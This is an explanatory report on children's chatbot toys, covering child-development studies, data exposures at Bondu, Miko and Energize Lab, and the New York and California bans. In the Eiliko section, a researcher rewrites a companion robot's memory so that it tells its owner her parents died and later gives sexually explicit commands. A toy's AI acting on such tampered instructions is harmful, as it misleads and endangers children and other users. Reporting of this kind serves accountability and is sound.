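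Gabbo was also bad at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Almost any adult would have pretended to open it. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) offers the rule that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy," and Gabbo broke it by not going along with the child's idea. The toy did poorly in groups too. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's and ignored interruptions, and several children became visibly frustrated.

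These failures seem to make dependence less likely, because a toy that doesn't listen and can't accept a pretend present is less appealing as a companion. But fixing the mishearing would also make the toy more absorbing. As the technology improves, toys may misread children's feelings less often, but dependence may become a bigger problem. Studies of the toys on sale in 2025 are therefore a weak guide to what companies might sell in New York when the ban ends in 2032.

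### Older children mostly test the toys

In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 in two sessions at the University of Washington in October 2025. In small groups, the children played freely with Gabbo, Grem or Grok, all made by Curio. They also finished comic strips about things going wrong with an AI toy. The researchers analyzed about 262 minutes of video, the toys' conversation logs and the children's drawings.

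At first the children treated the toys rather like new classmates, asking about their names, birthdays and favorite colors. A girl the researchers call Ivy hugged one after hearing that its favorite number was seven. She was later disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to them at any time. No child in the study came closer to asking for constant company.

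The mood soon changed as toys went silent in the middle of an activity or lost track of a child's request for a story. When one kept sending children to Curio's app, two boys complained that it was advertising. Ending a conversation was also hard. The toys responded to the exact phrase "go to sleep," but a boy called Elias said "go to bed," and his toy kept suggesting things to do. He said afterward that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times." A toy can therefore be hard to leave even if it doesn't act sad, because its software recognizes too few ways of saying stop.

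Some children began to insult the toys, calling them "ugly" or "dumb," and one boy repeatedly said he wanted to kill Grok. The toys stayed cheerful, changed the subject or apologized. Dangol and colleagues worry that children learn nothing about limits from a playmate that accepts any treatment, whereas a friend would object or walk away. This supports the argument that children need some friction in their friendships. But these children got annoyed with an agreeable companion and were mean to it, rather than coming to prefer it to real people, as supporters of the argument usually describe.

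It isn't clear that bullying a chatbot toy does any harm. Children have always punished dolls and smashed toy cars, and Dangol and colleagues accept that pretend aggression is a normal way of exploring limits. To show harm, researchers would have to check whether children who bully a chatbot toy then treat their classmates any worse, which Dangol and colleagues didn't do.

In one comic, a toy forgets a child's friends and asks for a subscription to remember them. A girl named Sofia asked the toy whether she really needed to pay $4.99 a month. In another comic, a toy gives away a secret. Elias drew himself throwing it in the trash, while Ivy thought it should apologize and planned to stop telling it secrets. Children of this age can hold a grudge against a toy, which suggests they take its part in the friendship at least somewhat seriously.

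The sessions were short, adults were in the room, and the children belonged to a group that regularly helps the university design technology. A shy child alone in a bedroom might behave differently.

*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week workshop with 76 children, aged 7 to 9, at five elementary schools. Each child brought a toy from home, uploaded a picture of it, and chose a role, a personality and rules of behavior for its chatbot version. The child then talked or typed to the chatbot through a computer. Most children designed friendly characters with supportive roles, so marketing alone doesn't explain the appeal of a toy that acts like a friend.

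The children also questioned their creations closely, mostly about who they were and what they knew. When a toy behaved unexpectedly, they usually corrected it, kept trying or tested it again. They didn't seem to trust the toys blindly, but a classroom encourages checking, and the software let instructors add factual errors for them to find. Neither this study nor the one in Washington included children under 6.

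### What parents fear and what they have seen

In June, Gounardes cited figures showing that nearly two-thirds of parents feared AI toys would reduce time with friends and family, and that a similar share expected less time for other play. The play figure matches the result of a nationally representative poll of parents that Common Sense Media published in January 2026. In that poll, 28% expected the toys to reduce traditional play a lot.

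Only 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to serve as a companion, while 56% said they didn't. Yet nearly half had bought or considered buying an AI toy or device, according to Common Sense Media. These parents may be hoping for a tutor and overlooking the words "best friend" on the packaging. This is a problem for toymakers, because their main selling point to children is companionship, which most parents don't want.

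These are forecasts, and many of the parents who made them had never owned such a toy. Common Sense Media nevertheless wrote that its testing had "confirmed" the concern about traditional play. The organization's own researchers did the testing, so it could not show whether children with a toy like Miko 3 spend less time playing with building blocks. To measure displacement, researchers would have to record how children spend their afternoons before and after they get a chatbot toy, and compare them with children who get a different new toy.

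The result would depend on what the toy replaced. In the same poll, 23% of parents said they were likely to use AI toys instead of screen time. A child who talks to a plush panda instead of watching cartoons for half an hour probably loses little and might gain some practice at conversation, but missing half an hour with a grandparent would be a real loss. A survey question about "traditional play" can't separate these cases.

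Curio told Education Week that it designs its products with "parent permission and control at the center." Such controls may help a family limit a toy's use. But Common Sense Media found no protections against attachment or dependency in the products it tested, so parents would have to notice either problem themselves.

### What conversational machines can teach

Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could help children develop communication skills. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* draws on a survey, focus groups and a workshop with people who work in early-years education. Participants could also imagine the toys helping with language, but thought they shouldn't be children's friends. They feared that any benefits would go only to families who could afford the toys.

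These are informed opinions, not results. *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), an announcement from CHIA, the Cambridge AI center that Gibson co-directs, presented support for language development as a research finding. But the university's longer account attributes the idea to practitioners, some of whom thought the toys might eventually help.

Better evidence comes from machines built for narrower tasks. In an experiment published in *Child Development* in 2022, Ying Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged 3 to 6 to hear a story from either an adult or a conversational agent, with or without questions along the way. The questions improved children's understanding about as much when the agent asked them as when the adult did. Murray and colleagues also cite a study in which a chatbot improved results in elementary school classes in English as a foreign language.

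Some work with autistic children is also promising. In a 2018 study in *Science Robotics*, Brian Scassellati and colleagues put a social robot in the homes of 12 autistic children for a month. Each child spent 30 minutes a day with the robot and a caregiver on activities such as storytelling and seeing another person's point of view. Afterward, the children were better at sharing attention with adults, even without the robot there. The sample was small, but the researchers used the robot to bring children and adults together rather than to displace human contact.

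These results are not evidence that Gabbo or Miko 3 has the same effects. The story reader asked questions about a particular book, and the robot led set activities with a caregiver taking part. A chatbot toy has no lesson to finish, and much of its appeal is that a parent can leave the room. According to Murray and colleagues, researchers have called for systems designed for specific educational goals, unlike the general-purpose chatbots in today's toys. Common Sense Media says there is no evidence that AI toys teach better than traditional toys or a parent. When a parent is busy, though, the realistic alternative to an AI toy may be television.

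The studies suggest that a toymaker could keep much of the educational value without making a toy that acts like a child's best friend. For example, a plush owl can read a book and ask why the bear was hiding without remembering the child's secrets or pleading for another story. Such a toy would probably also stay legal in New York.

### The missing studies

R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher, has said that the full long-term effects of AI companions won't be known "until the first generation raised with them grows up," Daily Voice reported. Effects on adult friendships may take that long to appear, but a year would be long enough for researchers to see whether children lose interest after three weeks, talk to their parents less, or become upset when the toy is taken away. Dangol and colleagues have called for studies of this kind because children's expectations may change as they get used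 to a toy.

The most useful experiment would randomly give families one of two versions of the same toy. One would remember the child, claim to have feelings and object to goodbyes, while the other would only answer questions and tell stories. Comparing them could separate the effects of simulated friendship from those of a talking toy in general, and would test the distinction that New York's law depends on. Including the youngest children would be ethically difficult, since researchers would be giving some of them the features they suspect of causing harm.

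New York's ban gives researchers time to study how chatbot toys affect children's development. A three-year-old who joined a study in early 2027 would be eight when the ban expires. Researchers could follow children whose families already own the toys, and they could compare New York with states where sales remain legal. These comparisons would be hard to interpret because parents who buy chatbot toys may differ from those who don't, and Amazon's removals of the toys affect families in every state.

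The ban also makes experiments harder to run in New York. A university that gave chatbot toys to 200 families there might be distributing them illegally, because the law has no exemption for research. It could recruit families in New Jersey instead, or invite New York children to play with the toys in a laboratory, but a few supervised visits would miss the months of use at home, which matter most. Toymakers have less reason to pay for long studies of a product they can't sell in the state. A company might still fund one if it expected good results that could persuade lawmakers not to extend the ban, but a company that expected bad results could wait until 2032 without funding a study.

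## What the toys record and how the data has leaked

The privacy risks of chatbot toys are better documented than their effects on children's development. In early 2026, outsiders found that two toymakers, Bondu and Miko, had left records of thousands of conversations with children open to strangers. A larger exposure, at Energize Lab, became known that October. Federal law already requires companies to protect such data, and New York's ban on new sales doesn't require anyone to delete it.

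### What the microphone and camera pick up

A push-to-talk button gives a family the most control because the toy should record only while the child presses it. A toy with a wake word has to keep its microphone on to detect the word, although a well-designed one discards everything it picks up before then. A toy that listens constantly may record anyone in the room.

The toys PIRG tested in 2025 differed in when they listened, according to Briefly's *Trouble in Toyland*. Miko 3 recorded once its conversation mode was on. Curio's Grok rocket waited for a wake word and kept recording for about ten seconds after someone spoke. FoloToy's Kumma bear listened continuously and sometimes joined conversations that had nothing to do with it.

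In its 2026 tests, PIRG found that the Grok rocket and the Ropet Kamomo robotic pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, Daily Voice reported. Curio may have changed the rocket's software since 2025, or PIRG may have meant that the microphone stays on, as it must for any toy to detect a wake word. The difference matters because sound that a toy discards immediately never reaches a server. In a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, two US senators asked Curio whether its toys send voice recordings to any outside database or server.

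The Ropet pet also unexpectedly photographed a PIRG researcher, even with Minor Mode on, a setting that Ropet claims prevents new photos. I find this more troubling than the constant listening, since a careful parent who had switched the setting on would have had no reason to keep checking. Daily Voice didn't report whether the photos left the toy.

A toy also picks up the voices of people whose families never agreed to the recording, such as a friend who comes over to play. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked Bondu whether it protected the privacy of children who talk to another family's toy.

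### Where the data goes and how long it stays

What a child says to a chatbot toy usually passes through several companies. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, the security researcher Joseph Thacker (2026) worked out that Bondu's servers send a language model the child's profile and earlier conversations along with each new question. Bondu's software used both OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. The use of Gemini is surprising because Google has a rule against products for minors, though Bondu may have used it for something other than talking to children.

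Privacy policies are an unreliable guide to who receives the data. Curio's policy once listed OpenAI and Perplexity, another AI company, among the firms that collect or keep information from children. By February 2026 Curio had removed both, and the senators asked why. The removal alone doesn't show whether Curio stopped using them. The Verge reported in December 2025 that Miko's terms allowed it to share data widely, including with advertising partners.

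Companies may keep the text of a conversation longer than the audio. Bondu automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period, which Thacker praised, but it had kept a transcript of practically every conversation. A toy with a memory needs some stored text, but an intruder can search text much more easily than audio.

Miko's privacy policy allowed the company to keep biometric data, such as a face scan or voiceprint, for up to three years after the family last used the product. If a child played with the robot for four years, the company could keep data from the first day for up to seven years.

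Some toys let parents read transcripts as a safeguard, but the company has to store those transcripts, which adds to the data that can leak. Deleting the data is also complicated. The senators asked Miko how it removes a child's data from backups, logs and other companies' systems. Hassan asked Bondu whether it checks conversations for evidence of a crime before a parent deletes them. This matters because the parent deleting a conversation could be the person the child was talking about.

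### Anyone with a Google account could read Bondu's chats

Thacker looked into Bondu because a neighbor had ordered two of its plush dinosaurs for her children and asked him whether the toys were safe. On January 10, 2026, his friend Joel Margolis began examining the website and the phone app's connection to Bondu's servers. About 30 minutes in, Margolis noticed an unfamiliar address, console.bondu.com, in the technical information the site sends to browsers.

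Margolis expected the page to be a portal for parents, but logging in with his ordinary Google account opened Bondu's administration panel. Thacker's account also worked. Neither man had any connection with the company, and neither had to guess a password or break encryption.

The panel contained transcripts of tens of thousands of sessions. Hassan (2026), citing *Wired*, put the number at more than 50,000. It also showed:

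- children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes;
- the names of family members;
- the goals parents had set for their child;
- each toy's battery level, whether it was awake and its approximate location, based on its internet address.

Someone using the panel could also restart the toys and update their built-in software, but Bondu had made it impossible to listen through a toy's microphone or change its replies during a live conversation.

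The researchers found a second flaw, in the system that supplied data to the app. The server sent a child's profile to anyone who guessed its ID, without checking whether they were allowed to see it, and closing the panel alone would not have fixed this.

Margolis emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 that afternoon, then reached the chief executive through LinkedIn. He sent the full report at 6:44, and Bondu took the panel offline ten minutes later. The company had fixed both flaws and others it found itself by the next day, and started setting up a program to reward researchers who report problems. Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026) reported, citing *Wired*, that Bondu relaunched the portal the next day with authentication measures.

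Bondu told the researchers that its access logs showed no outside visitors except them. If the logs were complete, no stranger misused the data. Hassan asked the company to explain how it knew that nobody else had gained access. She warned that criminals could use a child's details for identity theft and that private chats could help someone lure a child into danger.

After Bondu locked out strangers, there was still the question of who inside the company should be able to read the chats. Bondu stated on its website that only "authorized core team members" who needed personal data could see it. But Thacker learned that everyone on the team had access because they all shared the customer support work. Hassan asked how many employees that was and whether Bondu would restrict their access.

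### Miko's replies were open to the public

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, questioned several toymakers in December 2025. In its reply, Miko promised to collect no more data than it needed. The senators' staff then tested a Miko 3 by capturing the traffic between the robot and the company's servers.

The traffic led them to an unsecured collection of audio files. It appeared to contain everything Miko robots had said to children since December 2025, according to the February 11 letter published by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2026). Anyone could download the robots' side of "thousands – if not tens of thousands" of discussions. The senators called the testing preliminary.

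The files held the robot's voice but not the children's, which makes this exposure less serious than Bondu's. Still, the robot's replies often included names and details of conversations, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*. A hypothetical reply such as "I'm sorry your dad moved out, Emma" would reveal most of what the child had said. Miko took the files down after receiving the senators' letter.

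When the senators had earlier asked about children's privacy law, Miko cited its certification by kidSAFE, a private program. In the February letter, the senators asked what testing kidSAFE had done before certifying the robots. Bondu's website also displayed two certifications. A parent who relied on such seals would have learned very little about whether strangers could reach the data.

### An intruder could change what the Eiliko robot said

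The exposure at Energize Lab, which makes a small companion robot called Eiliko, was far larger. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's entire active fleet of 68,000 robots. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Verge, reports that the data included more than 31,000 profiles of children. Photographs of children and short audio recordings were stored at public web addresses.

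Adults use Eiliko too, so New York might not treat it as a children's toy. The company's software analyzed conversations to build profiles of users, including their personality traits. It described one woman as feeling isolated and finding it hard to trust her family. Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide" and found passages in which users asked about death.

Azdoufal could also alter the robots. With a reporter's cooperation, he rewrote the memory of an Eiliko she had bought, and it told her that her parents had died in a car crash. It still warned her against getting into a stranger's car, so some of its safety filters were working, but in a later test it gave her sexually explicit commands. He said an attacker could make similar changes to every robot at once.

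This privacy problem also affects what toys say. Even filters that a company has carefully trained and tested may not control a toy's speech if a stranger can rewrite its instructions. When the reporter asked her robot whether it shared what it heard, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." Energize Lab later would not answer questions about the exposure.

### What federal law already requires

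The main federal law on this data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It covers personal information that online services, including connected toys, collect from children under 13, the same age group as New York's ban. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes the detailed rules under the law.

A company must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects a child's information. It must also let them review and delete the information, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Reminder* (2018) explains. EdLaw's *Security, retention and deletion* quotes the rule's requirement for "reasonable procedures" to keep the data confidential and secure.

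The FTC strengthened the rule in 2025 and generally gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply. The amendments extended protection to biometric identifiers and required a written security program, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Publishes Amendments to COPPA Rule*. Companies also need separate consent before disclosing a child's data for purposes that aren't "integral" to the service. Sending a question to a language model to get the toy's answer is presumably integral, while sharing it with an advertiser isn't. In its commentary, the FTC also calls for consent before a company uses the data to train AI, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025).

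The amended rule bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. They need a written policy that states why they keep the data and for how long, according to Gunster's *Aligning Retention Schedules with COPPA's Deletion Mandate*. The rule doesn't set a single maximum period, so Miko's three-year retention period isn't automatically illegal. But the company would have to explain why it needs a child's biometric data long after the child has stopped using the robot.

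The Bondu and Miko exposures became known before the April deadline, but the duty to take reasonable security measures is much older than the amendments. An administration panel open to anyone with a Google account seems very hard to defend as reasonable.

The FTC has used COPPA against toymakers, with modest results. The electronic toymaker VTech agreed in 2018 to pay $650,000 over information it collected from hundreds of thousands of children, according to The Verge's *Electronic toymaker VTech settles for $650,000 with FTC over children's privacy suit*. That is at most about $3 a child. In 2025 the government accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robots, of collecting children's locations through its app without their parents' consent. A court ordered Apitor to delete the data and pay $500,000, but suspended the payment because the company couldn't afford it, according to the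 Justice Department's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co* (2025).

COPPA can be expensive for a bigger company. TikTok agreed in August 2026 to pay $400 million, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. A startup with a few employees or an anonymous vendor abroad has less to fear.

### Why New York's sponsors wanted more

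Senator Gounardes's office called chatbot toys "virtually unregulated" in its June release, published by the New York State Senate. This is wrong as a description of privacy law, and the release didn't mention COPPA. But it cited the Miko exposure, so the sponsors were probably more worried that the existing rules had prevented so little.

COPPA depends heavily on parents' consent, and parents often don't know what they have agreed to. Thacker thought Bondu had disclosed its data collection in its privacy policy, but he doubted that most people would read it. The law also does little to reveal bad security before a leak. Bondu's flaws were discovered because of a neighbor's text message, and Miko's because Senate staff tested a robot.

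These are good arguments for inspections, larger penalties or a short legal limit on how long companies may keep recordings. They are weaker for this ban, because a robot that records a kitchen all day but never asks about feelings would probably stay legal. Attorney General Letitia James can also already sue under COPPA, which state attorneys general can enforce.

### Data the companies already hold

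The ban does not directly address existing recordings, transcripts and photographs. A company can comply and still keep every conversation it has stored, and toys already in New York homes can continue collecting more.

Over time, the ban should reduce the number of children whose conversations companies collect. It might also encourage toymakers to drop long-term memory, which would remove one reason to store transcripts. But a toy with little memory, such as Miko 3, can still leave a lot of data on a server.

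For data that companies already hold, COPPA is more useful than the ban. A parent can demand deletion at any time. When a parent lets a child's subscription lapse, the company must delete data it no longer needs even if nobody asks, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Provides Insight into COPPA Deletion Requirements*. A family that has stopped using a toy would still be wise to send the request, because a parent can't easily check that the company has deleted the data. Deletion can't remove copies that a stranger has already downloaded.

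## California's ban and other government action

New York is the second state to ban chatbot toys. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a similar bill, SB 867, on September 10, 2026. California's ban starts on January 1, 2027, about seven weeks before New York's. It also covers toys for older children and lets injured buyers sue, but it ends more than a year earlier. Other governments have mostly tried safety rules or studies.

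### How the two bans differ

California bars toys that include a "companion chatbot," a term from its 2025 law on chatbots that act as friends. The signed text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit | Toys for children under 16 | Toys for children 12 or younger |
| Type of chatbot | Capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Designed to simulate a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue |
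| Exemptions | Business and technical bots, limited video game bots, simple voice assistants | Business, efficiency, research and technical systems |
| Forbidden acts | Making, selling, exchanging, possessing for sale, offering to retailers | Making, selling, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing |
| Who can sue under the ban | Anyone with an "injury in fact" | The attorney general, against operators |
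| For how much | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation |
| Start | January 1, 2027 | February 22, 2027 |
| End | January 1, 2031 | February 22, 2032 |

For a toymaker, the definition of the chatbot may matter more than the age limit. California's definition covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs," and it doesn't mention unprompted questions about feelings. A company that removed those questions would, on the ordinary reading, avoid New York's ban, but its toy would probably still be illegal in California. The company also couldn't defend itself in California by saying it never designed the toy to be a friend, because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do.

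Removing the toy's memory is a better defense in both states, because a toy whose memory of the child is erased every night can hardly sustain a relationship. But California's definition refers to a relationship "across multiple interactions," and that phrase, like New York's wording, might include several exchanges in one conversation.

California exempts video game bots that talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex, but that won't help the maker of a plush bear. It also exempts stand-alone voice assistant speakers, but only if they don't sustain a relationship with the user or tend to stir the user's emotions. A panda-shaped speaker that sets timers and plays songs might qualify, but it almost certainly wouldn't if it told a child "I missed you."

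The two states also define a toy differently. New York's definition depends on what the manufacturer intended, with advertising as evidence. California's covers any product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16, so a vendor that advertises an adult desk companion to toddlers would find it hard to argue that the product isn't a toy.

New York forbids distributing chatbot toys, so its ban may apply to a charity that gives them away. California's ban doesn't list distribution, so the same giveaway would probably be legal there.

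### A robot for 14-year-olds

Suppose a company sells a talking robot, designed for 14-year-olds, that remembers its owner and asks about the owner's feelings. New York's toy ban doesn't apply, because the robot isn't for children 12 or younger. The company can't sell it in California before 2031, however well its safety filters work.

The company would still have to change the robot for New York. Levy reported that the state's October chatbot law protects everyone under 18. The robot could therefore answer a 14-year-old's questions and play games, but it couldn't pose as a friend.

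California's bill originally covered toys for anyone under 18. Lawmakers lowered the limit to 16 on August 27, four days before the final votes. A robot really meant for 17-year-olds is therefore outside both toy bans, but its maker would have to be careful about showing younger teenagers in advertising.

### A panda for a family in each state

Suppose a retailer sells two $120 chatbot pandas in March 2027, one to a family in Los Angeles and one to a family in Albany, and that the toy meets both states' definitions.

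The Los Angeles family can sue the retailer or the toymaker if it has suffered an injury in fact (an actual harm). The minimum award is $1,000 per violation, more than eight times the panda's $120 price, and the right to attorney's fees makes such a small case worth a lawyer's time. A child's serious distress would probably count as an injury. It is less clear whether a family that was happy with the panda could sue. The parents could argue that they lost $120 on a product nobody could legally sell them, and the retailer would reply that they got what they paid for.

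The Albany family has to leave any lawsuit under the ban to the attorney general, who may be able to sue only the toymaker.

An ordinary shop therefore faces more legal risk in California, but a company that runs the toy's software may face more in New York, where one violation lasting 30 days could cost it $450,000. California families would have to win 450 claims at the $1,000 minimum to reach that sum.

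The California Retailers Association asked lawmakers to make shops liable only if they "knowingly" sold a banned toy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026). The final law has no such condition, so a shop can lose a case even if it believed a supplier's assurance that the toy contained no companion chatbot.

California's attorney general will probably be able to act too. SB 867 gives the attorney general no new power to sue, but the state's Unfair Competition Law already allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation when a business breaks another law. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend up to about $850,000 a year investigating and prosecuting violations of the ban, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). That would pay for a deputy attorney general, an investigator, a technology specialist and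 a legal secretary. The department told lawmakers that its existing budget couldn't cover the cost, and SB 867 provided no money. Unless lawmakers fund the work separately, enforcement may depend mostly on families.

### How California passed its ban

Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced SB 867 on January 5, 2026, two months before Gounardes introduced New York's bill. The Senate passed it 39–0 on May 28, and the Assembly passed an amended version 74–1 on August 31. Assembly Member Carl DeMaio, a Republican, cast the only vote against it, as he had in committee. The Senate approved the amendments the same day, by a vote that LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026) lists as 40–0 in one place and 39–0 in another. Newsom received the bill on September 9 and signed it the next day.

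*First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, a release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, correctly describes California's ban as the first in the nation. The ban became law before New York's, although New York's legislature had passed its own in June. One paragraph of the release still gives the age limit as 18, which shows how late the limit changed.

The committee analyses list eight supporters and two opponents. Children Now, a California advocacy group, was the bill's sponsor, meaning the main outside group behind it. It argued that companion chatbots use memory and persuasion to build relationships with children who can't yet reliably tell a human relationship from an artificial one. The other supporters included the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and CALPIRG, PIRG's partner in the state.

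The pediatricians said these toys differ from traditional ones because companies design them to simulate emotional attachment. They also assured lawmakers that the bill wouldn't prohibit "educational technologies or ordinary interactive toys." That is probably true of a toy that only reads stories aloud. But the law has no exemption for education, and a robot tutor that chats like a friend could easily count as a companion chatbot.

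Much of the evidence before the committees was about teenagers and apps. Padilla's main example was Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after forming a romantic relationship with a chatbot. The pediatricians cited a survey in which 33% of young people said they used AI companions for social interaction and relationships. This evidence helps explain why California's age limit is higher than New York's, but none of it involved a toy, so it is weak evidence about how chatbot toys affect young children. PIRG's 2025 tests, which the analyses quote at length, are more relevant.

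Besides the retailers, the Civil Justice Association of California, which lobbies for limits on lawsuits, opposed the bill. It argued that the definition of a toy was too loose and would invite litigation over products not sold primarily as toys. In August, lawmakers specified that a toy must be a physical product, which rules out apps. The objection still has some merit, because the same amendment replaced the test of the manufacturer's intention with a wider one based on design, marketing or manufacture, and many gadgets appeal to both 15-year-olds and adults.

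In 2025, before he signed SB 867, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. In his veto message, quoted in California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), he warned that the bill might unintentionally ban these products for minors altogether, when young people need to learn to use AI safely. SB 867 is explicitly a ban, but it covers a much narrower class of products, so a 15-year-old in California can still talk to a chatbot on a phone. In the month he signed SB 867, Newsom also signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits, Levy reported.

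Padilla presented the four years as time to update safety rules. But SB 867, like New York's law, doesn't require anyone to study the toys or write those rules.

### Other states

California and New York appear to be the only states with a ban on chatbot toys as of early December 2026. Maryland considered regulating the toys instead. The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* (2026), which 11 delegates introduced on February 12, would have set safety, privacy and labeling requirements.

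A Maryland bill would have required manufacturers to carry out child safety assessments before selling a toy, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026). It covered any device with machine learning or conversational AI that was marketed to children or used primarily by them. This definition is much broader than New York's and would have included a robot that has no memory and doesn't engage with a child's feelings. The bill had died by June, Pluribus News reported.

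Lawmakers in Oregon and Washington passed more general chatbot bills in early 2026. *AI in Toys* (2026), a report by the industry's trade group, The Toy Association, described both bills as awaiting a governor's signature and noted that they could apply to AI products of every kind. The Oregon bill restricts chatbots from simulating emotional dependence and bans reward systems based on engagement, which appears to cover features like Miko 3's daily bonus of gems. Washington's bill restricts companies from fostering emotional attachment and requires hourly reminders that the user is talking to an AI. These bills resemble New York's October law more than its toy ban, since a company can keep selling a toy if it changes how the toy behaves.

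### Two bills in Congress

Representative Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, introduced a bill for a national ban on April 20, 2026. It would forbid making, importing, selling or distributing a children's toy or child care article that contains an AI chatbot, according to his office's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026). The ban would start 180 days after enactment, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) could order recalls and impose penalties, according to PolicyRisk's *Ban AI Chatbots in Children's Toys* (2026).

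Moore's bill would close two gaps in New York's law. The bill applies to chatbots in general, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by removing memory or emotional questions. It also covers child care articles, which would include a talking bunny sold as a sleep aid. But PolicyRisk lists only one cosponsor, Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina.

Moore and Foushee also introduced the House version of the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companion chatbots for all minors, whether or not the chatbot is in a toy.

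A bill to study AI toys has advanced further. Senators Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat from Illinois, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced it on July 29, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it on August 5, according to *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026). The bill would require the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to begin a study within six months of enactment, but it would not stop any sales. Within two years, the CPSC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to give Congress a joint plan for making the toys safer.

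The study would replace much of what New York lawmakers cut from their own bill in May. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026) lists its subjects, which include differences between stages of development, educational results, the use of parental controls and the handling of children's data. The bill uses the same federal definition of a toy as New York's law, but it covers any toy that can hold an open-ended conversation. If Congress passed it by the end of 2026, the joint plan would be due by the end of 2028, well before either state's ban expires. The bill gives the National Academies no deadline for finishing the study, so the agencies might have to write their plan without its results.

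Neither the ban nor the study appears to have become law by early December. If Congress doesn't pass the two bills before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### What the federal agencies have done

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they limit use by children and how they comply with the children's privacy law COPPA. The FTC issued the orders under its authority to conduct broad studies that don't have a specific law enforcement purpose.

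No toymaker is on the list. The inquiry covers the companies' own chatbots, not toys that other businesses build with their models, but it could still be useful because OpenAI's models and Alphabet's Gemini are both used in toys. When Duckworth's office mentioned the inquiry in August 2026, it cited no findings. The FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Washenko (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, but that investigation is separate and isn't about toys.

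The CPSC can recall a toy that chokes or burns a child. In January 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, Amy Klobuchar and Ed Markey asked the agency how many AI toys were in American homes and stores, what independent testing the toys went through and whether it needed more authority. The agency later told Congress that it lacked explicit authority to evaluate mental or emotional harm, according to Duckworth's office.

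Peter Feldman, acting chairman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), told toy companies at a trade fair in February that the agency is "not a content regulator" and has always dealt with physical injury (Feldman, 2026, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*). He wanted the industry to set its own standards for AI, within the agency's authority.

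Under this policy, the CPSC could clearly recall a talking bear whose battery overheated. Its authority is less clear if the bear told a child where to find matches and the child got burned. Feldman excluded physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation." A toymaker would say the match caused the burn. The agency could answer that talking is part of the bear's operation, but Feldman didn't sound eager to make that argument.

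Feldman also said the CPSC had found no evidence that AI in toys had injured a child. This is a fair point for the toymakers, but the agency relies on injury surveillance and incident reports, and a hospital record of a burned hand may well not include the fact that a toy had explained how to strike a match.

### Europe's rules for connected toys

The European Union has chosen safety rules over a ban. Its new toy safety regulation, adopted in late 2025, requires manufacturers of digitally connected toys to assess risks to children's mental health as well as the physical hazards that concern the CPSC. Most of the regulation doesn't apply until August 2030, five months before California's ban ends, so California lawmakers will have little experience of it when they decide what to do next.

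## Reactions to the ban and the case for safety standards instead

The US toy industry also prefers safety rules to a ban. After Hochul signed New York's law, The Toy Association said it opposes moratoriums, favors studying the toys and is developing its own safety guidelines, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). Many child advocates wanted to go further than New York. By December 4, ten days after the signing, Amazon had removed most AI toys for children from its US and Canadian sites and eBay had banned them worldwide.

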